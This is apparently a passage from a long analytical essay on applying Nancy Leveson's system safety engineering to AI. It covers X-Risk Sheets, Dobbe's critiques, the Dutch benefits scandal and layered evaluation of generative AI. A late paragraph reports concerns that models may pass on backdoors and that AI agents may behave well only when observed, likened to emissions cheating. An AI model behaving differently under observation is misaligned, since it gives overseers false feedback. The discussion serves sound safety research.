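The more serious problem is that counting nines measures reliability. The same paper presents safety as an emergent property, citing Leveson for this, and she holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its vision and earn its reward 9,999 times in 10,000, achieving four nines of reliability while leaving the office dirty. In the invented hospital example, the model's reliability stayed at two nines while the number of errors reaching patients rose twentyfold.

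The best reply is that whether *p* measures safety in Leveson's sense depends on which event counts as a success. If success means that a year passes without an existential catastrophe, then *p* describes the whole arrangement of models, companies and governments, and so measures safety in her sense. Hendrycks and Mazeika use *p* this way in their calculation about the lifetime of civilisation. They took the idea of "nines of safety" from the mathematician Terence Tao, who proposed it in 2021.

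The reply works as a definition, but it makes the number much harder to estimate. A company can test a filter on 10,000 prompts and count its nines, but nobody can measure civilisation's yearly chance of avoiding catastrophe through repeated trials, so it has to be estimated from judgement or a probabilistic risk assessment. Using one unit for both makes it easy to mistake progress on the filter for progress on preventing catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to this when they write that anomaly detection can increase a system's nines by catching unusual behaviour early, which is true only if someone acts on the warning.

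### Design principles and contributing factors

The paper lists seven design principles that Hendrycks and Mazeika found in several safety-critical industries:

- *Redundancy:* similar components can stand in for one another.
- *Defence in depth:* several layers of protection back each other up.
- *Transparency:* people can understand the system and reason about it.
- *Least privilege:* each agent has only the permissions and power that its task requires.
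- *Loose coupling:* trouble in one part spreads slowly, which leaves time to react.
- *Separation of duties:* no single agent can control or misuse the system alone.
- *Fail-safes:* when the system fails, it does so gracefully.

Redundancy and defense in depth need more caution than the paper gives them, because engineers can apply either principle and still not get the protection they expect. The backup computer on the first Ariane 5 repeated the primary computer's error, and two AI models with similar training data could share a blind spot in the same way. The Bhopal plant had several layers of protection, but all of them were out of action on the same night.

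Hendrycks and Mazeika then turn to the organisation around the technology. They adapt a control structure diagram from Leveson's book to illustrate how complex such organisations are. An analyst using STPA would next use the diagram to identify unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, but Hendrycks and Mazeika list contributing factors instead.

The first factor on the list is safety culture, meaning the attitudes and beliefs of a system's creators towards safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote a 2020 presentation in which Leveson called it the most important thing to fix. The next is the cost of safety features, which matters because developers are more likely to include cheap ones. The list also includes monitoring tools, inspection and maintenance, the safety team's staff and computing budget, and the wisdom of an organisation's leaders. The remaining factors are pressures from outside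 or above: incentives within a field, the push to work faster or beat competitors, social pressure, and regulation.

The sources for this part come from rival schools. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Perrow, Todd La Porte and Leveson in the same sentence. La Porte studied high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that run dangerous technology with few accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argued against both Perrow's school and La Porte's in a 2009 paper. All three agree that accidents have organisational causes, which is the only point Hendrycks and Mazeika need. The schools disagree about the remedy, so a researcher can't learn from these citations whether to train operators better or redesign their equipment.

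### Research without a direct path to one failure

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the systems view to answer a sceptic who might ask a safety researcher which catastrophe a project would prevent, and how. They argue that the question assumes a chain of events from a root cause to a failure, whereas accidents in complex systems have many causes, some of which feed back on one another. Anyone who insists on a direct link to one failure will therefore dismiss work on causes that are indirect but important. They cite Leveson, Dulac and colleagues in support, and conclude that researchers may justify a project by its effect on a contributing factor.

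Leveson's theory supports part of this. On the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a better system for reporting near misses might have saved 193 people, even if its designer had never thought about bow doors. But this shows only that indirect work *can* reduce risk, and Leveson's method requires the analyst to establish whether a given project does. She rejects chains of failures, but she still expects an explanation of how the harm would come about. For example, when Rismani and colleagues found that an ethics team might send its requirements too late, they traced the effects of the delay through missing filters to harmful images. The path was indirect, but they wrote it down so that a colleague could dispute any step.

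Anomaly detection, the paper's running example, illustrates such an explanation. An anomaly detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything in its training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect it to nearly every concept in their guide. It identifies hazards, reduces operators' exposure to them, adds a layer of defence, can trigger a fail-safe, and reduces alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because most alarms are false.

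An example with invented numbers illustrates the last claim. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. Staff then face about 10,000 alarms a day, of which nine are real. If researchers cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, staff face about 109 alarms, and about one in twelve is real. The detector catches no more attacks than before, but staff now have a reason to read its warnings. The benefit depends on whether the company employs someone to read the alarms and lets that person block users.

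Other indirect benefits are much harder to check, and the paper's own examples suggest that the standard is too easy to meet. Hendrycks and Mazeika assessed five published papers and listed safety culture, or an improvement to it, among the indirect benefits of four. One paper qualified by creating a metric and another by introducing several new ideas. A third, which proves that optimal agents tend to seek power, qualified by making researchers take the problem more seriously. Most machine-learning papers introduce an idea or a metric, so on this evidence the argument could justify a very large share of research in the field.

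As a second test, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to show that a project improves safety more than it improves "general capabilities", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. Larger and better-trained models often detect anomalies better too, so a higher detection score may just reflect a more capable model. Researchers should therefore measure both. For anomaly detection, Hendrycks and Mazeika plot detection performance against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images, and show that some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy. The test counts against a good deal of work that researchers describe as safety research, including some training on users' preferences, because users prefer more capable models.

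This keeps out projects that might do harm by speeding up AI, but it does not establish that a project does any good, since a paper with no effect would also pass. Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend ranking problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, but they score these from one to three by their own rough judgement.

They also apply the systems view unevenly. In an appendix, they use it to argue against abstract research on perfectly safe AI, on the grounds that people usually discover the crucial variables of a complex system by working with it. Yet they concede that such research can clarify goals and reveal future failures, which are indirect benefits of the kind they count in favour of other projects.

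### X-Risk Sheets

The five assessments are worked examples of an *X-Risk Sheet*, a 15-question questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own papers. In the first four questions, they briefly describe how the work reduces existential risk, which hazards it affects directly, which contributing factors it affects indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a large loss of life. The next four are tick-boxes on matters such as whether the results are fragile and whether the method would put its users at a competitive disadvantage. Six more concern the balance between safety and capabilities, including one where researchers name a way their work could hasten danger. In the last question, they can record any doubts.

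Some of the answers are candid. According to the sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool, the method lowers accuracy on normal images and raises the cost of training. For these reasons, most image classifiers in practical use are trained without it. In the sheet for their own *Jiminy Cricket* paper, which tests whether agents behave morally in text adventures, Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that they sped up a common software library and so contributed slightly to general capabilities. In the sheet for the power-seeking theorem, the answer to the question about hastening danger is "N/A".

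A comparison with STPA shows how much the borrowers had changed.

| | STPA | X-Risk Sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the analysis | A system with controllers and feedback | A research paper |
| Loss | Whatever stakeholders cannot accept | Permanent damage to humanity's potential |
| Hazard | A state of the system | A possible feature or effect of future AI |
| Result | Safety requirements | Written answers and ticked boxes |

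In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika listed eight hazards that they called speculative: weaponisation, enfeeblement (people losing skills and control as they delegate to machines), eroded public reasoning, objectives that only approximate what people want, the lock-in of one group's values, unexpected new abilities, deception, and power-seeking. Leveson would not call all of these hazards. Value lock-in is closer to a loss, and deception is a behaviour that might or might not put a system into a dangerous state.

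There were good reasons for these changes. Nobody could draw the control structure of an AI system that did not exist, and most researchers have no say in how companies use their work. They do choose what to study, so it is sensible to want a tool for that choice. But a sheet obliges nobody to do anything, whereas a requirement from an STPA has an owner who either meets it or doesn't. Researchers also fill in the sheet for their own papers and have an interest in favourable answers, and under the instructions no individual answer settles whether the work is relevant.

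The example sheets were also filled in too late to change any decision about the research. All five papers had already appeared, between 2018 and 2021, and two of them were by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues. A sheet could redirect a project only if the researchers filled it in before starting and were willing to drop the idea.

### From agenda to textbook

Hendrycks carried the same ideas into works for wider audiences. In 2022, he and Thomas Woodside published *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of online posts, one of which applies the study of complex systems to AI safety. They then wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) with Mazeika, moving the emphasis from research projects to the organisations that develop AI. In it, they look for leaders committed to safety, staff who take personal responsibility, and a climate in which people can raise concerns without fear of retribution.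 They also warn that apparently harmless errors can combine into a catastrophe.

Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) devotes a chapter to safety engineering, covering safe design and rare but extreme events. Its reading list includes Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, Perrow's *Normal Accidents* and two books by Nassim Taleb on extreme events. Unlike readers of the 2021 agenda, students who work through this list will read Leveson's theory in her own words.

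Other authors took up the four-part division of the field but changed the meaning of systemic safety. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* it concerns the wider context in which people use an AI system, including cyberattacks that AI makes worse. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists it among the main approaches to safety, but describes it as ordinary software security that protects the AI system itself. Hendrycks and colleagues had meant almost the reverse, the use of machine learning to improve security. In both later works the term helps to organise a survey of the field, which is evidence that the idea was cited, but not that it led anyone to choose a different project or run a different analysis.

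The emphasis on safety culture raised the practical question of how an outsider could tell whether a developer has one. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests borrowing from the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses the culture of nuclear facilities by examining their leaders' commitment, training, communication, reporting systems and spending on safety. Under the proposal, AI developers could have to supply similar evidence or score well enough in an independent assessment. An assessor can look for these things in a company, but a new benchmark in a research paper, which the X-Risk Sheets credit with improving safety culture, would count for very little in such an assessment.

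*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which also draws on system safety, is more doubtful about treating culture as a safeguard. The paper argues that an organisation cannot install a safety culture like a piece of software and expect a predictable reduction in risk. Culture affects which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but somebody still has to carry them out. The paper's example is an employee who foresees a failure and refuses to proceed. A good culture makes refusing easier, but whether the refusal stops the project depends on who has the authority to overrule it.

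## Roel Dobbe's system safety programme for AI

Roel Dobbe studied control engineering in Delft and Berkeley, and worked at the AI Now Institute in New York before returning to Delft. He applies Leveson's ideas to AI that governments and companies already use, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika used them to organise research on future risks. His main claim is that nobody can judge whether an AI model is safe without examining the people and institutions around it.

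### Real accidents and the 2016 problems

In 2020, Dobbe and Inioluwa Deborah Raji wrote a short workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They took three of the problems that Amodei and colleagues had listed in 2016 and looked for real events that fitted each one.

They chose two fatal car crashes to illustrate unsafe exploration, in which a system does harm while it is still learning. In March 2018 a self-driving test car from Uber killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to review how operators behaved but rarely used it. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, because it did not distinguish the truck's white side from the bright sky. The driver could have overridden the software, a property that AI researchers call safe interruptibility, but had come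 to rely on the car and did not react.

Raji and Dobbe slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the main causes lay in how people engaged with the safety features and not in the features themselves. They give Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash, but Dobbe's later account of the same investigation gives the operator's behaviour as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors. In both crashes, the software also failed to recognise something in the road. The cases show that the 2016 list leaves out important causes, but those on it still matter.

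Raji and Dobbe illustrate negative side effects with a lawsuit against Netflix, which had exposed private information about its customers by releasing viewing records for a public contest to improve its recommendations. The designer of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase would presumably have preferred to keep the vase. Netflix, however, stood to gain from the release that harmed its customers, so a better statement of the designer's goals would not have removed the conflict. Netflix cancelled the contest after the lawsuit, but Raji and Dobbe doubt that it would have done so without the unusually strong protection that American law gives video records.

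Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with a cancer hospital in Houston that spent $62 million over five years on an advisory system based on IBM's Watson. Privacy laws prevented it from using patients' records, so it drew on official guidelines and journal articles. No doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients. They add that a new drug, approved in 2018 on results from only 55 patients, led experts to rewrite the guidelines for lung cancer but would not have changed Watson's advice. The drug example illustrates the weakness of learning from published studies, but it cannot explain why the project ended, because their own source reported the end in 2017.

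### Who decides what is safe

Accident reports don't settle who should decide what counts as safe. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) address this question in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* by distinguishing two situations that value alignment researchers tend to merge. In *normative uncertainty*, a standard of good behaviour exists but the machine has yet to learn it, while in *normative indeterminacy*, people have not agreed on a standard for it to learn. A benefits office, for instance, has to decide how many honest families it may investigate to find one fraudulent claim. Data on past decisions would show what officials did, but not what number is acceptable.

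Dobbe and colleagues take the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that none is better than the others. Chang had a single decision-maker in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues treat the hard choices in an AI project as political because the parties have different interests and unequal power. This helps explain why STPA has no rule for trading one loss against another, since an engineer who supplied one would be settling a dispute on other people's behalf.

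They want developers to identify these choices early and give the people affected a way to influence them. Following another philosopher, Elizabeth Anderson, they regard dissent as feedback that the current specification needs to change, so a public objection serves the same purpose as a sensor reading in a chemical plant. But feedback helps only if the controller responds to it, and people may deliberate at length without agreeing, while somebody at the benefits office would still have to choose a number.

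### Seven lessons from Leveson

Dobbe (2022) gives the fullest statement of the programme in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He takes seven lessons from Leveson's 2011 book and matches each with an implication for AI and a strategy.

| Leveson's lesson | Implication for AI | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system | Use the hazards to design both the technology and its oversight |
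| Chains of events cannot describe accidents adequately | Think in terms of constraints | Decide which constraints apply and who enforces them |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Write down the conditions for safety | Specify what each controller must know and be able to do |
| Operator error is a product of the environment | Align how designers, operators and affected people understand the system | Give operators several ways to act, time to act in steps, and a chance to undo mistakes |
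| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include software and its suppliers in the analysis | STPA |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Keep checking after deployment | Audits, investigations and reporting systems |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build an organisation that can learn | Fair procedures for handling mistakes |

### Hazards in the whole system

Dobbe illustrates the first lesson with predictive policing, in which a program estimates where crime will occur. Developers can try to remove bias from the program's output, but police officers decide whom to stop and arrest, and their records become the training data for the next version.

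A test of the program would miss the problem. In an invented example, two districts each have 100 offences a month. The police send eight patrols to the first district and four to the second, and each patrol records five offences, so the records show 40 offences in the first and 20 in the second. A program trained on these records predicts the same numbers for the next month. The police divide their patrols the same way again, so the new records match the prediction. Yet an offender in the first district is twice as likely to get caught, and the records don't show that the two districts have the same number of offences.

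Dobbe would extend the boundary of a predictive policing system beyond the program to include the source of its data and the use of its predictions, so that the analysis covers discrimination by the police. An analyst who examined only the program would find nothing wrong with it. He recommends including the conditions that designers can influence, because they can turn those into requirements. Someone else must be responsible for the other conditions, so the analysis also has to cover the institutions that oversee the system. This may not help a developer who sells to the police, since widening the analysis gives the developer no authority over patrols.

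### Constraints instead of root causes

After the crash in Florida, Tesla stated that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer. This describes a chain of events with two failures. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also examined what had allowed those events to happen. They found that Autopilot's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

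Dobbe derives constraints from these findings. The car must prevent the driver from being inattentive for long periods. Either its vision system must detect predictable obstacles, such as a crossing truck, or the car must restrict the system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. Such a restriction makes the car safer even if the vision system does not improve. The manufacturer is responsible for the restriction and can build it into the car, whereas a warning in the manual relies on the driver. Laws, company rules and a habit of reporting problems can also enforce constraints.

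Dobbe sees a similar weakness in causal methods for making algorithms fair or explaining their decisions. With one such explanation, a rejected applicant learns what would have led to a different result, but may be unable to make that change. The parallel with accident investigation is loose, because these methods relate a person's characteristics to a decision and do not reconstruct a sequence of events. But both approaches tend to leave the institution out of the explanation.

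### The curse of flexibility

The strength of materials limits what an engineer can add to a machine, but software has no comparable limit, so developers can keep adding functions until nobody fully understands the result. Leveson calls this the *curse of flexibility*. She traces nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She thinks the worst problems arise when nobody understands what the software should or should not do. Outsourcing adds to the danger by separating the programmers from the people who know the work.

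Dobbe considers large language models an especially bad case and calls them "unsafe by design". They are complex and can do many things, and their developers struggle to impose safety requirements on them. This changes Leveson's idea somewhat. Designers of ordinary software add each function deliberately and could leave it out, but a language model acquires many of its abilities in training without anyone specifying them, and its users then find purposes for them. The usual remedy of building less into the software is therefore harder to apply, though a hospital or a government office can still limit the tasks it gives the model.

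He also wants hazard analysis to cover the business arrangements behind the software. Many organisations build AI applications on cloud platforms that bundle data, models and maintenance. At the invented hospital, the contract might allow the supplier to replace the model without notice, and the pharmacists would then no longer know its typical mistakes. An analysis that includes the supplier would lead to a requirement that it warn the hospital in advance. Whether the hospital could get this requirement into the contract would depend on its bargaining power, and Dobbe worries that a few large companies control the infrastructure.

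### Operators, drift and blame

Much of the press coverage of the Tempe crash focused on the operator. The NTSB also criticised Uber for having no adequate way to deal with complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when automation usually works. Dobbe concludes that designers have to shape the operator's environment, and that stricter procedures are not enough. He is sceptical of laws that only require a person to oversee an AI system. That person may approve whatever the system proposes and then take the blame for failures that no one at that level could control.

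To detect drift, he recommends audits that cover every level of the control structure, including the people affected, and that do not punish those who reveal problems. Staff avoid reporting systems when the form is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear that someone will use a report against them.

Dobbe's approach to blame follows Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot who describes a "just culture". An organisation with such a culture examines mistakes separately from performance reviews, allows appeals, and decides in advance who takes part and who chooses them. Even in aviation, which is known for its safety culture, Boeing bypassed checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed.

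### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dobbe uses a Dutch scandal to show what analysing controllers adds to a discussion of error rates. He writes that the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud. Many families built up large debts and had to sell their homes or cars, and he also reports forced divorces and suicides. In a 2020 report whose title refers to the processing of applicants' nationality, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that a risk classification system had played a part.

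Dobbe goes through the four conditions a controller has to meet and calls them collectively a "process model", a term Leveson reserves for the controller's model of what it controls. The last column of the table adds examples of what each condition might have required.

| Condition | Dobbe's diagnosis | What it might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No safeguards for families | No accusation without evidence about the family's own conduct |
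| Action | The system informed decisions about families | A way for officials to halt or reverse a demand for money |
| Observation | Illegitimate inputs | No use of nationality, and a record of successful appeals |
| Model | No idea of the consequences for citizens | An estimate of what a wrong accusation would do to a household |

Dobbe argues that if the authorities' model had included the effect of a wrong classification on a family's finances and health, they could have formulated constraints against unjustified accusations. Under Dutch law, these would have included legal protection and due process for people who disputed a decision. Appeals protect families and also help the agency discover wrong classifications, because without them its data would not distinguish a wrongly accused family from a fraudulent one.

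This explains the harm better than it shows how anyone would have prevented it. An agency that counted undetected fraud as a loss, but not wrongful accusations, could meet all four conditions, with accurate data and firm control, and pursue innocent families more efficiently. Whether meeting the conditions protects families depends on the list of losses, which the families had no part in writing.

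In the same passage, Dobbe describes System Risk Indication (SyRI), a legal instrument that let the Dutch government build risk profiles to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. In 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that SyRI and its legislation violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges objected that the legislation gave no information on which facts could justify a finding of increased risk. The ruling did not concern the accusations against the childcare benefit families.

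### Reliability in the *International AI Safety Report*

In January 2025, 96 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full *International AI Safety Report*. It covers the risks of general-purpose AI and mainly technical ways to reduce them. The experts described system safety as a way to control hazards throughout a system's life cycle by combining engineering and management, but left it out of their executive summary. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) welcomed this description but criticised most of the rest of the report.

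Dobbe begins with the experts' definition of a system as AI models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the users. The experts define safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and they found that no current method can reliably prevent even plainly unsafe ones. He regards this as a finding about the reliability of models rather than their safety. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and still help a malicious owner persecute a group of people. A weather model that is often wrong may be safe to use in aviation, because new measurements correct its forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

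Dobbe also objects to developers finishing a model before they add safeguards, such as filters or further training on human feedback. He accepts that these may make the model more reliable, but he wants developers to start from the context of use, establish what safety requires there, and derive the model's requirements from that. If safeguards only reduce the number of unsafe outputs, some will remain, and the organisation has to arrange its work so that these do no harm, or reconsider using the model. He adds that once developers can foresee a malfunction, they should not rely on ordinary users to spot it.

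Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and he gives two arguments. The first is that safety belongs to a system in a context, and a general-purpose model has no fixed context, so calling the model safe is meaningless. The second is that a model that can do more things is more complex and so brings more sources of hazard. If the first argument holds, calling the model unsafe is just as meaningless. Yet when Dobbe asks whether general-purpose AI systems are fundamentally unsafe, he answers "In some ways, yes." That answer must rest on the second argument, which is an empirical claim. He supports it with the history of software, not with measurements of AI in use.

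Neither argument rules out the safe use of a general-purpose model. A hospital that uses one only to draft medication instructions has a definite system to analyse. Dobbe would prefer simpler models, which engineers can examine more easily, for many safety-critical purposes. That is reasonable where a simpler model does the job well enough, but a hospital would have to compare the two, because the simpler model might make more mistakes.

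### Past disasters and risk "from AI"

In July 2026, Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs published *Unsafe at any AUC*, which extends this criticism to the whole AI industry. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), in which Ralph Nader argued that car makers as well as drivers were responsible for road deaths. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.

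The paper identifies six problems that lay behind past disasters and also occur in AI companies. Organisations underestimate risks, reward the wrong behaviour, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users. Silicon Valley Bank is an example of suppressing bad news. Its risk model showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank, so the bank changed the model's assumptions. It collapsed about two and a half years later. Boeing is an example of bad incentives, because business pressure led it to suppress much of the safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX. It argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence, although the two versions differed in important ways.

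The closest parallel in AI is an American program that selected patients for extra care, using their past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with the same conditions because they had received less care, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this even though they had been worried about bias.

The cases were selected because researchers had already found these problems in them, so they show how disasters can happen but not how often rushed or secretive companies have them. The evidence for the remedy, the systems approach, is thinner. Kroll and colleagues credit it with "substantial progress" in high-stakes uses of AI and cite three works. Dobbe co-wrote two of them, including a 2024 empirical study of machine learning in the public sector with Delfos and other colleagues. In the same paper, Kroll and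 colleagues list it as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness will carry over to AI. They also fear that the more detailed an analysis is, the more readily people will mistake passing it for being safe.

They reject questions of risk "from AI", whether these treat AI itself as a disaster or concern hypothetical future inventions. System safety supports part of this position. Leveson argues that harm arises from interactions within a system, so an analyst should ask how a powerful model would gain access to anything dangerous. But her discipline gives no reason to ignore systems that do not exist yet, and engineers analysed the hazards of a spacecraft for an icy moon before it flew.

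Kroll and colleagues also say that writers on catastrophic risk believe traditional safety concepts will not work for AI and "must be reinvented from scratch". They cite a 2008 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues. The 2021 agenda only partly supports this claim. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that older methods would carry over, but they warned only against relying on them exclusively. They cited Leveson, adapted their categories of risk from a US Department of Defense framework, and suggested that high-reliability organisations might operate future AI systems. They also discussed Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the 737 MAX, all of which reappear in *Unsafe at any AUC*. A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed much more from Leveson, in a paper that Kroll and colleagues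 do not cite. A fairer criticism would be that these researchers knew about safety engineering and still proposed mostly work on models.

### Whether work on models is misdirected

Even if no model is safe in isolation, Kroll and colleagues still see reason to improve models. They call good performance and robustness necessary for responsible design, though not sufficient for safety. Leveson, and Dobbe after her, hold that high reliability is not even necessary for safety. This disagreement matters less once one considers what else could prevent a model's errors from causing harm. Pilots can cope with a poor weather forecast because they have other information. The experimental insulin algorithm sets doses without anyone's approval, so a patient's safety depends much more on the algorithm.

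Work on a model also reaches every organisation that uses it. Let *p* be the model's error rate. For each organisation, let *n* be the number of answers it receives in a day and *m* the share of errors that get past its own safeguards. The number of errors that do harm each day is then

p × (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + n₃m₃ + …)

The table gives invented figures for three organisations and a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

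| User | Answers a day | Errors | Share that get past safeguards | Harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1,000 | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Insurer | 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Airline | 500 | 5 | 0% | 0 |

If researchers halve the model's error rate, the total falls from 14 to seven without any action by the three organisations. The formula also illustrates Dobbe's side of the argument, because the hospital's managers may respond to the better model by doubling the number of drafts, which brings their harmful errors back to four a day. In practice *p* also varies between organisations, because a model's error rate depends on what people ask it to do.

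Some dispositions in AI models matter more than ordinary errors because they undermine the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that one compromised model could pass on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger, to the models other developers build from it. They also thought that an AI agent might learn to behave well only under observation, much as Volkswagen designed cars to get past emissions monitors. Every organisation using such an agent would receive false feedback, so the pharmacists and managers around it could follow their procedures perfectly and still misjudge how it behaves.

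Dobbe's own framework calls for research on this problem. He writes that people who control an AI system need a model of how it behaves. He also wants safety requirements to pass down from the context of use to the AI model, so somebody has to know whether the AI model can meet them. His argument therefore leaves room for researchers to study the problem but limits what they may claim. They can report that a model deceives testers less often than its predecessor did, but they need to know where and how people will use it before calling anything safe.

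### Power, affected communities and the rule of law

Leveson's theory already includes politics, since her control structure extends up to the legislature and stakeholders choose which losses to prevent. But her diagrams mainly show the government imposing safety constraints, and in the Dutch scandal the government itself endangered families. Constraints on a government have to come from courts, independent regulators and human rights treaties, as they did when the court in The Hague struck down SyRI. Dobbe treats due process as a safety constraint, which gives the rule of law a specific function in the control structure.

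Dobbe also warns that any hazard analysis redraws and imposes power relations. Whoever draws the diagram decides who counts as a controller and whose complaints count as feedback. He does not think this is necessarily bad, but he wants analysts to be open about it and vulnerable people and communities to have a say when designers set up a system and its oversight.

He doesn't explain how to fill that seat, and the experience that Kroll and colleagues review is mixed. In Wikipedia's ORES project, community members could examine test versions of machine-learning models, adjust their settings and relabel the training data, and they resolved many biases and errors. But a 2025 study of the American AI industry by Kallina and colleagues found that companies mostly sought commercially valuable information, usually consulted people late, and rarely included people whom the product affected but who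 did not use it. The Dutch families were in that position, because it was officials who used the risk classification system.

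## Evaluating AI systems together with their users and institutions

Dobbe wants the people and institutions around an AI model to be part of the analysis from the start of a project. Researchers at Google DeepMind had the narrower aim of including them in tests of the model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework for doing this with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video.

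For Weidinger and colleagues, evaluating a risk means choosing a harm, measuring something observable that can stand for it, and judging the result against a standard of what is good or safe enough. Developers mostly did this for a model's outputs. Weidinger and colleagues wanted evaluators to do it at three layers, each including more of the model's surroundings.

| Layer | What evaluators examine | Main methods | Who is best placed to do it |
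|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its training data, its filters and its outputs | Benchmarks, human ratings, adversarial testing | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | People who use the system or see what it produces | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of use | Companies that build applications on the model |
| Systemic impact | Institutions, the economy and the natural environment | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and other outside groups |

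A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an intended result for each. In adversarial testing, people or programs try to provoke a harmful output.

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and they can begin some of the work on the outer layers before a release, for example by studying how a comparable technology affected jobs. The layers also overlap. In user tests, an evaluator may find that a model works worse for one group, which may be an early sign of unequal effects across society.

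### Misinformation at each layer

In May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. Testing the image generator could have shown that it makes convincing pictures of explosions, but not that journalists would believe one or investors would react.

Misinformation is the main worked example in the 2023 paper. At the capability layer, evaluators can measure whether a model's statements are true, for example by checking them against Wikipedia or asking whether a reliable source supports them. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model gives false answers learned by imitating human writing. Such tests become outdated as knowledge changes and are hard to apply where people dispute the facts.

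Whether an output is true is an incomplete measure of its danger. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but unlikely to fool anyone. Weidinger and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluations at this layer also measure how credible the output looks and how much its content matters to society. Automated scores can estimate credibility by comparing a generated picture with real ones, but critics have found that these scores match human judgements of quality poorly. A fake video of police violence could do more harm just before an election, but "newsworthiness" is difficult to quantify, and Weidinger and colleagues would ask journalists and fact-checkers to draw up the criteria.

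At the human interaction layer, researchers measure whether people are deceived. They show participants real and synthetic material and ask which is which. Several studies found that AI-generated misinformation deceives people more easily than misinformation written by humans. Other experiments test whether people change their views after reading AI-generated text.

Research at this layer can also expose problems with a remedy. For example, a company might label synthetic content so that people can recognise it, but earlier research on such labels found that they can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled content. Weidinger and colleagues want researchers to test whether this also happens with generative AI. Testing the labelling software alone would not reveal this effect, because it would only measure whether the labels were correct.

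At the systemic layer, evaluators look for changes in a whole population. They can track public trust in the media, or estimate how much of what people read and watch is synthetic and misleading. One group of researchers compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. Weidinger and colleagues also include tests of watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark content as synthetic, in this layer. That placement is odd, because these tests measure a program's ability to detect a watermark rather than a change in a population.

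A second layer of evaluation can reverse the result of the first. In an example with invented numbers, Model A answers 2% of questions falsely, and its users notice half of the false answers. Model B answers 4% falsely, but it displays its sources in a way that helps users notice 90% of the false answers. Users therefore miss a false answer on 1% of questions with Model A and 0.4% with Model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
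|---|---|---|
| False answers | 2% | 4% |
| Share of false answers that users believe | 50% | 10% |
| Answers that mislead a user | 1% | 0.4% |

An evaluator who tested only the capability layer would prefer Model A. One who also tested the models with users would prefer Model B, which misleads users less than half as often as Model A. Neither evaluator would learn whether the misled users spread the falsehood, for example by publishing it in a newspaper.

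### What came from Leveson and what did not

Weidinger and colleagues cite Leveson on safety engineering's shift from examining components to examining whole systems. They argue that the evaluation of generative AI needs the same shift, because software and people interact very freely.

The second idea is that whether a capability does harm depends on context, so they consider tests of a model's capabilities necessary but insufficient. They also follow Leveson in favoring early repairs, which usually cost less than late ones.

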